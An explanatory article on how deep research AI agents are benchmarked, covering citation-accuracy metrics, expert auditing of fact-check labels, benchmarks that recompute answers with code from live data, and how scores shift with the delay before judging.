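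More searching made the third result worse. The cited pages supported 78.6 percent of GPT-5.4's claims when it could make at most two tool calls (such as searches), 45.9 percent with ten calls and 16.7 percent with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80.0 to 57.9 percent. Onweller and colleagues conclude that models mix up facts when they have too many sources. That may be right, but a report based on two calls can cite very few pages, so the high starting figures probably rest on few claims. The pairing rule may also add to the decline if longer reports put more sentences before each link.

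### Ten claims scored in several ways

Here are ten constructed claims from a report on whether to open a budget hotel in Lisbon. The letters stand for linked pages.

| | Claim | Link | What the page shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Visitor nights rose 6 percent last year. | A | The same figure |
| 2 | August is the busiest month. | A | The same statement |
| 3 | The city has 40 budget hotels. | B | The same figure |
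| 4 | Three of them opened last year. | B | Only two openings |
| 5 | An average budget room costs 95 euros. | C | The same figure |
| 6 | Budget rooms cost more in Lisbon than in Porto. | C, D | C has only Lisbon's price and D only Porto's, but together they support the claim |
| 7 | A hotel permit takes eight months. | E | The page does not load |
| 8 | Hotel wages rose 5 percent. | F | An article about car insurance |
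| 9 | A new metro line opens next year. | none | |
| 10 | Student travel is growing. | none | |

The report has nine claim-link pairs, because claim 6 has two links. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) defines the two numbers that FACT produces. Citation accuracy is the percentage of citations that support their claims, and effective citations is the average number of supported citations per task. Pages A, B and C support claims 1, 2, 3 and 5, so the report has four effective citations and an accuracy of 4/9, or 44 percent. This counts the dead link as a failure. Excluding it would give an accuracy of 4/8, or 50 percent.

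FACT judges each pair separately, so both links for claim 6 fail. *Wyvern* (2026), a paper on generating reports with text and images, uses two older measures that allow for joint support. Citation recall is the share of all claims whose cited pages together support them. Claims 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 pass, so recall is 5/10. Citation precision is the share of citations that are useful. For a supported claim, a citation is useful if its page alone supports the claim or if the other cited pages would not be enough without it. Both links for claim 6 are useful, so precision is 6/9, or 67 percent.

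LiveResearchBench separates missing links from bad ones. Claims 9 and 10 lower only its score for missing or misplaced links, called citation association. For citation accuracy, Wang and colleagues use a judge with web access that groups claims by link, so it opens each page only once. It counts three types of error:

- **Invalid link:** the page does not open. The Lisbon report has one, for claim 7.
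- **Irrelevant link:** the page is about something else. The report has one, for claim 8.
- **Unsupported claim:** the page is relevant but does not support the claim. The report has three, one for claim 4 and two for claim 6.

Claim 6 counts twice because Wang and colleagues expect every page cited for a claim to support it. Wyvern's precision measure gives full credit for the same two links. The same report can therefore have a citation score of 44 percent or 67 percent, depending on the measure. The difference is largest for claims that combine sources, which are common in research.

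Claims without links need their own measure, because an accuracy measure that counts only linked claims misses them. On LiveResearchBench, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research covered 85.0 percent of the checklist items but scored only 30.9 for citation association, because it often left key statements without a link. Wang and colleagues also found reference numbers that did not match the list of sources, incomplete web addresses, and listed sources that the text never cited.

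### Why a raw count rewards length

Suppose the Lisbon report gains a chapter on the city's history with twenty linked claims, and the linked pages support ten of them. Its effective citations rise from 4 to 14 and its accuracy from 44 to 48 percent (14 of 29), but the company learns nothing more about hotels. FACT's repetition filter doesn't help, because it merges repeated facts only when they cite the same page, so one fact with links to five different pages counts as five pairs.

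In Du and colleagues' 2025 test, Gemini Deep Research had the most effective citations per report, 111.21, with an accuracy of 81.44 percent. Perplexity Deep Research had 31.26, with an accuracy of 90.24 percent. Dividing effective citations by accuracy gives about 137 total citations per report for Gemini and 35 for Perplexity. About 25 citations in a Gemini report were therefore unsupported, compared with about three in a Perplexity report.

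Training can increase the number of supported citations in a report while lowering the share of citations that are supported. *O-Researcher* (2026) describes how a team at the phone maker OPPO trained an open model, Qwen-2.5-72B, on examples of research. Effective citations rose from 8.96 to 22.63 per report, and the RACE score for report quality rose from 33.38 to 46.24, but citation accuracy fell from 44.27 to 29.13 percent. Dividing effective citations by accuracy gives the total number of citations, which implies that unsupported citations rose from about 11 to 55 per report. A further stage of reinforcement learning raised accuracy only to 31.99 percent.

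Meituan's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* recommends publishing the length of the reports with these figures, because the count of effective citations depends on length. Error counts are biased the other way, against longer reports. On LiveResearchBench's market analysis tasks, Open Deep Research averaged 91.9 citation errors per report and GPT-5 averaged 65.0, but without the total number of citations, these averages don't show which system cited more accurately. The share, the count and the length are most useful together.

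### A supported claim can still be false

Huang and colleagues point out that a claim supported by its source can still be false, because the source may be outdated, disputed or selectively chosen. The Lisbon report could take its permit rules from a page that predates a new law, its demand forecast from a hotel association whose figures the city disputes, and its occupancy rate from a single good summer, and all three claims would still pass a check against their sources.

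CompareDR's judge gives each claim two verdicts, one on the citation and one on the fact. Wu and colleagues instruct it to use only the pages the report cited for the citation verdict, but allow it to use other evidence for the fact verdict. A true claim with a useless link therefore passes on fact and fails on citation. If a page can't be fetched, the judge may not treat that as a contradiction.

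The reliability of the source also needs to be checked. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark checks every step from the claim to the citation, the passage and the source's reliability.

### Tracing claims that have no link

Writers do not repeat a link after every sentence, so a claim without one may still have a source. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 50 expert report tasks, therefore traces such claims back through the text. A model sorts the report's claims into six types. Type A claims have their own link. Types B and C have no link but rely on an earlier sentence, in the same paragraph or a previous one. Types D to F include remarks on the report's structure and claims with no recoverable source.

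One of their examples begins with a linked sentence about solar cells that exceed 45 percent efficiency in laboratories. The next sentence attributes the gain to layers of different materials. The following paragraph says that better efficiency will reduce the land needed for solar farms. Neither later sentence has a link, but both depend on the first. The judge therefore checks them against the first sentence's source. In general, the candidate sources for a sentence *s* are

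*V*(*s*) = *C*(*s*) ∪ the union of *C*(*k*) for every earlier sentence *k* on which *s* depends,

where *C* is the set of links attached to a sentence. These pages are only candidates, and the claim passes only if one of them actually supports it. A mistake in tracing therefore cannot make a page support a claim, but it can fail a good claim by sending the judge to the wrong page.

The example ends with an unsourced claim that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. The judge checks only types A to C against pages, so it does not compare type F claims like this one with any page.

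The early steps are less reliable than the final verdict. With the settings Han and colleagues chose, the model found about 91 percent of the claims that people had marked. Its F1 was 79.0 for separating checkable claims from the rest and 87.25 for deciding whether the evidence supports a claim. Errors from all three steps affect the final score.

### How well specialists check claims in their own field

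DEER still relies on pages that the report cites. Checking whether a claim is true requires searching the wider literature, and benchmarks usually trust experts to do this correctly. Huang and colleagues tested that assumption.

One study recruited doctoral students who had published as first authors in fields such as control theory, public health and education. Each student wrote six research questions in their specialty, and three deep research systems wrote reports on these questions. Each student then chose the three reports, one from each system, that they felt most confident about checking, and judged about 40 claims per report. The sample favoured important claims and claims that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful.

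A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Four out of five were real sentences that the researchers had altered to be wrong. In one, they swapped the papers supporting two findings. In another, they changed "one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in every 300. In a third, a factor "among" several became the "primary" one. The remaining tests were narrow claims that their cited source clearly supported. The specialists knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

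The specialists judged 60.8 percent of the hidden claims correctly. In the final test set, 120 of the 143 hidden claims had been altered, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84 percent. Most of the specialists' errors were therefore probably in accepting altered claims. These claims were designed to be hard to spot, and errors in ordinary reports may be easier to catch. Still, the result undermines benchmarks that use one expert's verdict on a difficult claim as the final answer.

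### Audit-then-Score

Huang and colleagues then changed the specialists' job from checking claims to settling disputes. Their procedure, Audit-then-Score, starts from labels that experts have written and repeats four steps:

1. A verifier (an AI agent that checks claims) judges every claim and gives its reasons.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits the verdict with its evidence.
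3. An auditor compares this evidence with the reasons for the existing label and accepts the change only if the new case is stronger.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and the verifier is scored against that version.

The specialists did this for three rounds, with a stronger verifier each time. They did not know how good the verifiers were, but the researchers had told them that both the agents' verdicts and their own contained mistakes.

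| Round | Verifier | Accuracy on hidden claims | Claims that needed expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The specialists did not simply defer to the verifier. In the first audit round, the verifier was right and the specialist wrong on 28.0 percent of the hidden claims, and the specialists corrected four-fifths of these errors. On another 16.1 percent, the specialist was right and the verifier wrong, and the specialists kept the correct label on more than four-fifths. After the audit, the specialists were more accurate than either they or the verifier had been alone. Some of this gain may come from looking at a claim a second time.

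Audit-then-Score reopens a claim only when the verifier's verdict differs from the label, so an error they share stays in the benchmark until a later verifier detects it. The verifier and the label were both wrong on 11.2 percent of the hidden claims, and none of those labels improved.

### The verifier's gains over earlier tools

DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own verifier, first reads the whole report to understand what a sentence refers to. It writes several search queries, retrieves documents and summarizes them. Then it asks specific questions of each document to recover details that the summary left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches once more before giving its verdict.

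Huang and colleagues compared it with earlier tools on 621 claims from 15 reports. They counted both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported. All the tools in this table ran on GPT-4.1.

| Tool | Accuracy | Precision (supported) | Recall (supported) | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | negligible |
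| FIRE | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 76.4% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | $1.16 |

About 59 percent of the claims were supported, so a rule that accepted every claim would have been at least as accurate as the first three tools. These tools rely on search snippets and often reject a claim when no snippet confirms it. SAFE accepted only 40.6 percent of the supported claims. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent adapted to check claims, instead accepted almost any claim on the right topic.

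The improvement is expensive. DeepFact-Eval would cost about $350 for a report with 300 claims, or $63 if it checked ten related claims at a time, while DEER's whole evaluation costs $0.50 to $1 per report. Running DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5 raised its accuracy to 87.2 percent.

### When labels drift towards the verifier

DeepFact-Eval had an advantage in this comparison. It was the verifier in the last two audit rounds, so its arguments had helped change the labels it was scored against. The specialists approved each change, but they saw only disputes raised by DeepFact-Eval and one weaker agent, and none from SAFE or the other older tools.

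The best independent evidence of DeepFact-Eval's accuracy comes from older datasets with labels it did not influence. Its verdicts matched 84.6 percent of the labels on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82.0 percent on Factcheck-Bench, a set of claims from chatbot answers. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to experts' questions, they matched only 55 percent of the labels in a sample. When experts re-examined 30 of the disputed ExpertQA claims without seeing the label or DeepFact-Eval's verdict, they agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28.

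Huang and colleagues estimate that its true accuracy is 94.7 percent on SciFact and 93.0 percent on Factcheck-Bench, because many of the disputed labels were faulty or ambiguous. These estimates are probably too high because the re-examination covered only disagreements, as it did for Mind2Web 2's 99 percent figure.

The risk grows if agents replace the specialists as auditors, which is the plan for most future updates. If the verifier and the auditor both trust recent preprints too readily, each round will move the labels further in that direction and later verifiers with the same habit will score higher. Huang and colleagues propose three safeguards:

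- Every version of the benchmark has a public list of changes, and every score names its version.
- The hidden test claims stay in place, so a fall in accuracy on them gives a warning.
- Experts audit the labels again once updates have changed more than 5 percent of the verdicts.

The hidden claims are a limited check because their errors were planted. They would reveal an auditor who stops noticing swapped papers, but probably not one who gradually adopts a mistaken view of an open question. The expert audit is the stronger safeguard. For this test set, 5 percent is about 31 claims.

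### What claim checking cannot see

Suppose the Lisbon report contains only true claims with good links. It says that visitor numbers are rising, competing hotels are full in August, and a suitable building is for sale. It recommends opening the hotel but never mentions that the city is about to limit new hotels in that district. Claim checking gives the report full marks because it covers only the claims the report makes, not the facts it leaves out.

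Emphasis is a similar problem. If the report mentions the limit only in a subordinate clause on page nine, the sentence still passes and counts as much as one about a minor detail, such as the colour of the building. Huang and colleagues rate each claim's importance from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (essential to the report's main argument), but they use the ratings only to choose which claims to check. A score could weight claims by these ratings, but it would still reflect each claim's importance to the report, not to the company making the decision.

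A report can also draw a wrong conclusion from true claims. For example, full hotels in August do not show that a new one would make money in February. The faulty step is often in a sentence that claim checkers skip. DeepFact's definitions exclude opinions, predictions and speculation because nobody can check them against a source, so they would exclude a recommendation such as "the company should open the hotel."

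DEER's results suggest that better sourcing does not always bring better analysis. Han and colleagues used a judge with expert guidance to score reports out of 10 on several qualities. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's score for information integrity rose from 2.27 to 6.92, but its score for sound analysis fell from 5.70 to 5.14. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with a smaller loss in analysis (6.21 to 6.05). Han and colleagues suspect that a large amount of outside material can make the question and the structure of the argument less clear.

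## Recomputing the correct answer at evaluation time

Some questions have one right answer that a program can compute from current data. Suppose the manager of a hotel chain asks an agent with access to the booking records, "What were last week's occupancy and average room price at each of our three Lisbon hotels?" The numbers change every Monday, but the calculation stays the same. A benchmark can store the calculation as code, run it whenever it tests a system, and compare the system's answer with this recomputed reference answer.

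Before benchmarks recomputed answers at evaluation time, people updated them by hand. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions such as which game most recently won the Spiel des Jahres, a German board game prize. Each question has an expected date for its next review. To keep the updates manageable, the researchers left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, which excludes share prices, weather and hotel rates. They also advised testing systems as soon as possible after each update.

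### The idea comes from database queries

Researchers who test how well models write database queries already compared the queries' results instead of their text. In these tests, a model receives a question in plain language and writes a query in SQL, the standard database language. Because many different queries can be right, researchers measure execution accuracy by running the model's query and a reference query on the same database and checking whether they return the same result. According to *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026), this is now the dominant measure in benchmarks such as WikiSQL, Spider and BIRD.

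An incorrect query can still return the correct result. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) gives an example in which a query omits the condition that a salary must exceed 50,000 but still passes if everyone in the test database earns more than that. A correct query can also fail because it lists the right rows in a different order.

The reference query may be wrong too. *SpotIt* (2025) describes one that should have excluded two values but excluded only the first, because the database read the second as the logical value "false". *GBV-SQL* (2025) reports 245 errors in the reference data of Spider's development set, including faulty queries, ambiguous questions and stray spaces in the database. Of these, 183 were in questions its model had failed and 62 in questions it had passed.

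When an agent answers in prose, the benchmark can compute the reference answer with code, but it needs a model to find the facts in the agent's answer.

### Ground-truth-as-code, step by step

Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Based Agentic Evaluation for Real-Time Data Science Tasks*, describe a method that they developed at Adobe and call ground-truth-as-code. It has four steps:

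1. An expert writes a typed Python function for each test request. "Typed" means that the function's definition fixes what kind of input it takes and what kind of output it returns, here a list of named facts with their values. For the hotel manager's question, the function would return six numbers.
2. At test time, a program runs the agent and the function in parallel on the same live data. Nobody stores the result beforehand.
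3. A model splits both outputs into single claims, as fact-checking tools do with reports. It keeps every claim in the agent's answer but only those facts from the function that are relevant to the request.
4. The model pairs the two sets one to one. Each pair either matches or doesn't, with no partial credit.

The split makes the layout irrelevant, because a table and a paragraph with the same numbers produce the same claims. If *S* is the set of claims that the agent stated, *E* the set of expected facts and *M* the set of matches, the three measures are

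- precision = |*M*| / |*S*|
- recall = |*M*| / |*E*|
- overlap = |*M*| / (|*S*| + |*E*| − |*M*|).

Tamhane and colleagues call the third measure accuracy. Suppose the agent's answer to the hotel manager makes eight claims. Five of the six expected numbers are right and one room price is wrong. The other two claims are that the chain's Porto hotel was full and that it rained in Lisbon. Precision is 5/8 = 0.63, recall is 5/6 = 0.83 and overlap is 5/9 = 0.56.

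The wrong price lowers all three measures because the answer makes a false claim and omits the correct price. The remarks about Porto and the rain lower precision and overlap even if they are true, since the function did not return them. The researchers intend this, reasoning that a good agent states only relevant facts. This rule suits a short data request but would penalize useful context in a research report.

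In one of the researchers' test cases, a risk committee wants a model that flags credit card accounts likely to default. The agent made about 14 claims, of which about 5 matched the 12 expected facts. It had chosen the wrong datasets and relied on a value that did not exist in the data. On a scale from 0 to 9, it scored 3.2 for precision, 3.8 for recall and 2.1 for overlap. But the judge also gave it 8.5 for tone and 8.0 for clarity, which raised the overall score to 5.1. A reader who saw only the overall score would not know that most of the claims did not match the expected facts.

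### How closely the method agreed with experts

To validate the method, three experts rated the agent's answers to 55 requests, and the researchers could compare pass-or-fail verdicts on 53 of them. The researchers tested the judge with the code, with a prose description of how to compute the answer, and with no reference. They measured agreement with the Matthews correlation, which is 1 when two sets of verdicts are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The last column of the table follows from the precision and recall they published for the verdicts.

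| Reference given to the judge | Matthews correlation | Verdicts that matched the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.427 | 34 of 53 |
| Prose description | 0.331 | 33 of 53 |
| None | −0.379 | 17 of 53 |

A correlation of 0.427 is modest. The experts' verdicts were split 25 to 28, so a judge that always gave the more common verdict would have matched 28 of the 53. If a pass is the positive verdict, as is usual, the judge with code passed all 25 answers that the experts passed and 19 of the 28 that they failed. The gain over prose, which the researchers describe as a 29 percent improvement in the correlation, amounts to one more matching verdict.

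The clearest result is that a judge needs some reference. Without one, the judge graded the agent against the agent's own declared checks and never examined the data, so its verdicts tended to be the opposite of the experts'.

The test was also limited. The requests covered only two early steps in building a predictive model, naming the goal and finding the right datasets, and the customer data was synthetic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran both the agent and the judge. Most importantly, the function in the published example only "retrieves and formats" a stored specification, although the researchers say the same design can recompute answers from live data. The study therefore barely tests how well the method handles changing data.

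Writing the functions takes experts longer than writing prose references, and Tamhane and colleagues did not study how to automate it.

### Financial questions with refreshed answers

Finance suits this design because data services publish prices and company figures in a form that programs can read. *FinSearchComp* (Hu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) contains 635 questions, of which 244 ask for current values such as IBM's latest closing price. For each of these, experts prepared a call to a data service and checked its output against the current value. The other questions have fixed, historical answers. Without search, no model scored above 2.2 percent on the current-value questions, so memory was of almost no use.

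*LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recomputes the correct answer to every question. Each item has a fixed question text with no absolute dates, a program and a matching rule. The program calls a professional data service and selects one value from the response, such as the most recent closing price of Beijing Automotive's Hong Kong shares. Every day, a job moves the program's date window forward, reruns the program and saves the dated result, without involving a person or a language model.

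The researchers also automated question writing, starting from the answers. Software queries the data service, lists the values a program can extract from each response, and filters out unsuitable ones. A language model then judges which values are worth asking about and words the questions, but it cannot choose or change an answer. This produced 3,320 questions, from which the researchers selected 153 for their daily test pool.

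They tracked 109 questions from September 14 to 16, 2026, and the correct answer to 76 of them changed at least once. When they tested the previous day's correct answers as a system's submission, those answers failed on 66 of the 109 questions on the second day and 68 on the third. Most of a leaked answer list would therefore be wrong a day later, whereas BrowseComp's stored answers stay valid for as long as the benchmark exists.

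LiveSearch can follow the same question from day to day, unlike benchmarks that replace their questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 57 of 85 questions correctly on September 14 and again 57 on September 16, but they were not all the same questions. It got 11 questions right on the first date and wrong on the second, and another 11 wrong on the first and right on the second. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since there was only one run per date.

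### Web pages without a data service

Many facts are only on ordinary web pages. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RT-QA for such cases, a set of 320 Chinese questions in 12 subject areas. One question is whether Beijing's National Centre for the Performing Arts has any performances tomorrow. Its stored script works out tomorrow's date, opens the centre's calendar in an automated browser and extracts the listings.

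An AI agent wrote these scripts by exploring each website, testing its code and comparing the output with a screenshot of the page. It produced a script in 71 percent of attempts, and 96.3 percent of those passed a human check. The researchers estimate that using the agent cut the human work per question from four hours to about three minutes.

During the six-day test in January 2026, about 5 percent of the scripts stopped working because websites had changed. A repair agent fixed all of them. But the repair starts only when a script crashes, returns nothing or gives an obviously invalid answer. If a redesigned page puts last year's figure where this year's used to be, the script may return a plausible wrong number.

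### Monthly rebuilds

*TimeSage-EV* (Yao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) bases its benchmark on 60 series of public releases, such as the monthly El Niño report from the US weather agency NOAA. Once a month, a script downloads the new data, rebuilds the material agents receive and derives new answers under fixed rules. Agents get the data up to the current period and all earlier reports, but not the newest report. By May 2026, this had produced 1,485 sets of questions, one for each series and period.

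The script computes some answers directly from the data, such as whether a price rose or which category a reading belongs to. Others, such as the causes of a change and the outlook, come from the withheld report, and a language model helps to extract them. These answers record what one institution concluded that month rather than a result computed from the data.

Across the series, the rate of change in answers between consecutive periods ranges from 0.13 to 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some series therefore need a monthly rebuild, while for others last month's answers would mostly still be right.

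### When the code and the agent read different data

If an agent reads a room price of 140 euros at 10:05 and the reference code reads 155 euros at 10:20, the benchmark marks the agent's answer wrong even though it was right when the agent looked. The benchmark can also mark a wrong answer right, if an agent copies an outdated price and the real price returns to that value before the reference code runs.

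Tamhane and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both reduce this problem by running the code and the agent at the same time. *LiveMCP-101* (2025), a benchmark of agents that use many online tools, runs a reference agent that follows a validated plan alongside the tested agent. But a deep research system may work for 20 minutes or more, so the reference and the tested system can read the data at different times even if they start together. A benchmark could run the code both before and after the agent and discard the question if the answer has changed.

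Another approach is to ask only about stable values. Hu and colleagues score all answers after the markets have closed, because the data services can lag and most cannot return the price at a given second. LiveSearch excludes values that change by the minute, since two refreshes on the same day would produce different answers. For American shares, it uses the price from the last settled trading day, so on Monday, September 14, the "latest" price was Friday's.

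Benchmarks can also accept a range of values. Hu and colleagues allow only rounding differences for shares in the main markets, but for exchange rates they accept anything between the day's lowest and highest rate, plus a margin. This can let outdated answers through. One example in their instructions to the judge, with invented figures, accepts any dollar-yuan rate from 7.1855 to 7.1934. The previous day's closing rate was 7.1900, so an agent that reported it would pass.

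These comparisons were also harder for the judge, which agreed with human checkers on about 92 percent of time-sensitive answers and 95.5 to 99.8 percent of historical ones. Code could compare the numbers more reliably once a model has found the relevant one in the agent's text.

The agent also has to know what day it is. Zhou and colleagues changed only the instructions they gave one model, Qwen3-235B. Its accuracy rose from 16.0 to 30.6 percent as they added reminders to use the current date, convert words such as "yesterday" into dates, and keep past events separate from present ones. If a benchmark doesn't give every system the date, its scores may reflect the systems' instructions as much as their search ability.

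### The need for an agreed definition

Code that computes the correct answer returns a number even when experts disagree about how to calculate it. An average room price, for example, can include or exclude taxes, breakfast and cancelled bookings. Whoever writes the function has to choose, and an agent that makes another reasonable choice gets a different result.

Hu and colleagues avoid financial measures that institutions calculate differently, such as share prices adjusted for past dividends and splits, or they state the method in the question. LiveSearch includes some adjusted prices, and agents often failed on them because public websites use other adjustment methods. For rarely traded shares, the reference used the last day with a trade, while agents reported the latest calendar day, when the trading volume was zero. Wang and colleagues count both mismatches as errors by the agent.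 This is fair if the question makes the definition clear, but otherwise the agent loses points for not knowing which database the benchmark uses.

The data source creates other limits. LiveSearch relies on a proprietary service that outsiders cannot use freely, so other researchers can check its saved answers but not recompute them. If a service has no data for a question on a given day, the question drops out of that day's test. The code can also fail when a data interface changes. Typed functions at least make such failures visible by reporting an error when the data no longer has the expected form.

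### What code can check in a long answer

For the request for three Lisbon hotels, code could list every qualifying hotel on the day of the test if a booking service lets programs access its data. The benchmark would then check only that the three hotels in the answer are on the list.

In a report on whether to open a budget hotel, code could check last year's visitor nights or the average room price in August if someone publishes the data, but it could not check the recommendation or the reasons for it. Yao and colleagues therefore score their agents' written reports separately, using a model judge for coverage, support and quality.

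The best model scored 93.8 out of 100 on identifying the current state of a series, but no model scored above 46.7 on the causes of a change or above 43.0 on the outlook. Some gap is expected, because explaining a change is harder than reading a table. But the reference for causes comes from a single institution's report, so an agent that names a different, defensible cause can lose the point.

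## How scores depend on the date of judging

Code that recomputes a reference answer should run at about the same time as the agent, because the correct answer can change. Cited pages can change too, and a judge that checks them may not open them until weeks after the agent did. Its verdict depends on when the user asks, when the agent reads a page, and when the judge reads that page. The judging delay is the time between writing an answer and scoring it.

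Suppose a user makes the Lisbon request on a Monday, for that Friday and Saturday night. Minutes later, the agent finds a room for 140 euros a night and cites the hotel's booking page. The verdict on this answer can change depending on when it is judged, even though the answer stays the same.

| When the judge opens the booking page | What it finds for those nights | Verdict on the price |
|---|---|---|
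| Monday, shortly after the agent | 140 euros | pass |
| Wednesday | 165 euros | fail |
| Thursday | A notice that blocks automated visitors | depends on the benchmark's rule |
| The following Monday | No prices, because the nights are over | nothing to confirm |

A delay can also hide a mistake, if a price that the agent got wrong happens to become right before the judge looks.

The meaning of a phrase like "next weekend" depends on when the question was asked. A judge that interprets it relative to the scoring date may check the wrong dates, so the benchmark needs to store the question's date with the answer. The date when an agent reads a page can also be misleading, because some systems read text that a search engine stored earlier. A price retrieved this way on Monday may already be a week old.

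### How EverydayBench scores an answer

Huang and colleagues at Stanford and other universities published *EverydayBench* in November 2026. Its judge reads the live pages when scoring answers. The 77 tasks cover eight areas, including shopping, travel, health and software. Of these, 25 require a comparison, 16 a lookup, 13 a finished product such as a file or tool, 12 a plan and 11 an analysis.

Each task has 7.6 success criteria on average, and at least three curators agree on them before any system runs. The curators test the criteria on good and bad pilot answers and revise them until valid alternatives pass and known failures lose points. The agent first receives only the user's request. When the same session resumes, it receives an instruction to return the result in a fixed format, with fields for the information the checks need.

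Each criterion goes to one of three kinds of check. The examples here apply them to the Lisbon request.

| Check | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct test by code | Anything that follows from the submission alone | Are there three hotels, and do the totals add up? |
| Comparison with the cited page | Facts that depend on the current web | Does the booking page show 140 euros? |
| Scoring by a model judge | Quality, and conclusions from several sources | Does the answer make the trade-offs between the hotels clear? |

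The curators also divide each task into about four components, such as a table or a written recommendation. GPT-5.4 scores each component against written descriptions of what earns a 1, a 3 and a 5. It also receives the results of the direct tests and page checks, but no single result can make a task fail. Huang and colleagues reason that one page that does not load may matter little to the whole answer. An answer in the wrong format scores 0.

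The pass mark is 85 percent, with no component below 3, so one changed price can turn a pass into a fail. With four equally weighted components, scores of 5, 5, 4 and 3 total 17 out of 20, or exactly 85 percent. If a price has changed by the time of judging and the judge lowers the 4 to a 3, the total drops to 80 percent and the task fails.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each passed 42 of the 77 tasks, the best result among the 23 configurations. Across all configurations, 32.3 percent of runs passed. These rates depend heavily on the 85 percent cutoff. Among the 19 configurations on the main leaderboard, 53.9 percent of runs would pass with a cutoff of 75 percent, but only 18.4 percent with a cutoff of 90 percent. The ranking barely changes between those two cutoffs.

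### The same answers, judged later

To measure the effect of delay, Huang and colleagues had the judge score the same answers to all 77 tasks three times. The average score fell from 68.98 percent to 63.01 percent after 20 days and 61.42 percent after 30 days. Since the answers were unchanged, the 7.56-point drop came from the judging. Random variation in the judge's verdicts is unlikely to be the cause, because five repeated scorings of another fixed run ranged only from 85.52 to 86.26 percent.

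The pass rate could fall by more than these average scores did. If every run on the main leaderboard lost five points, the share that passed would drop from about 32 to about 18 percent, because many runs score just above the cutoff. This is only a rough illustration, since the actual loss was probably uneven, with a few tasks losing a lot and others nothing.

Huang and colleagues also ran three agents twice, 30 days apart, and had the judge score each new set of answers soon after the agents finished. Scores did not decline systematically, and the agents ranked in the same order by average score. On individual tasks, 299 of 342 pairwise orderings of the agents (87.4 percent) stayed the same. The tasks were therefore about as easy to solve a month later, and scores fell only for the old answers.

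The judging delay must therefore be equal for all systems in a comparison. If one team submits answers on the day it produces them and another submits answers that are 20 days old, the average scores of two equally good systems could differ by six points. The top three pass rates on EverydayBench are 54.55, 54.55 and 49.35 percent. Pass rates are a different measure, but if the delays differ, a 5.2-point gap is not reliable evidence that one system is better.

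### Is the answer still useful, or was it correct?

A judge that reads the live page measures whether the answer is still useful. Huang and colleagues want this because answers based on outdated content help users less. A judge that reads the page as it was when the agent wrote the answer measures whether the agent reported it correctly. On Wednesday, the Lisbon answer with the old price is no longer useful, even though the agent copied the price correctly.

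*Mind2Web 2* comes closer to measuring correct reporting, because its team saves the cited pages before the judge agent runs and can rescore answers later with the same evidence. This works well only if the team saves the pages soon after the answer, because a page saved three days later shows the hotel's price on that day, which may have changed.

For comparing agents, judging whether they correctly reported what they read seems fairer than judging their answers against live pages, since no agent can prevent a hotel from raising its price. But live judging also measures things agents can influence, such as whether they choose a hotel with a fixed rate or warn the user that only one room is left. A correct claim such as "140 euros on Monday at 10:00" stays true after the price changes, but only a page saved at that time can confirm it. A benchmark that saves the pages and also checks the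 live ones can report both results.

The decline from 68.98 to 61.42 percent may also include losses unrelated to usefulness. A page can change or disappear, or it can block the judge's software while still showing the right price to a person. The three averages do not show how much each of these contributed.

*When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) suggests that the distinction matters. Its researchers went back to pages cited in ExpertQA, the set of answers to experts' questions, and compared them with passages from 2023. They first counted a page as available if the server returned status code 200, which means success. On that basis, 274 claims seemed to have lost the support of their source. But 217 of the 274 responses (79 percent) were unusable:

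- 96 were error pages, substitute pages or parked domains.
- 73 were blocks or challenges for automated visitors.
- 48 were empty shells or partial pages.

Only 57 apparent changes remained. These pages had about three years to change, so the proportions may differ after 30 days. The study also found that some answer systems cite pages that are harder to retrieve than other systems do. Ranking systems by how well their old citations hold up would therefore partly rank them by how easily software can open their sources.

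### How fast live services change

Agents also get information from online services that programs can query directly. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such services return the same result twice. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.

The benchmark generates its own tasks. One agent pursues a goal on live servers, and a model turns the successful run into a list of effects that any correct solution must produce, such as a call to a suitable tool or a certain value in a result. The benchmark scores tested agents on these effects and never grades their final answers. The study covered 750 tasks, 121 servers and 24 models.

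Kamiński and colleagues measured change by repeating the calls from 246 recorded runs. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33 percent returned an identical result, 67 percent returned a different one, and 0.4 percent failed because the interface had changed or the data had disappeared. The rates varied widely by field.

| Field | Completed calls | Identical results |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 29 | 90% |
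| Finance and markets | 74 | 58% |
| AI and agent tools | 115 | 36% |
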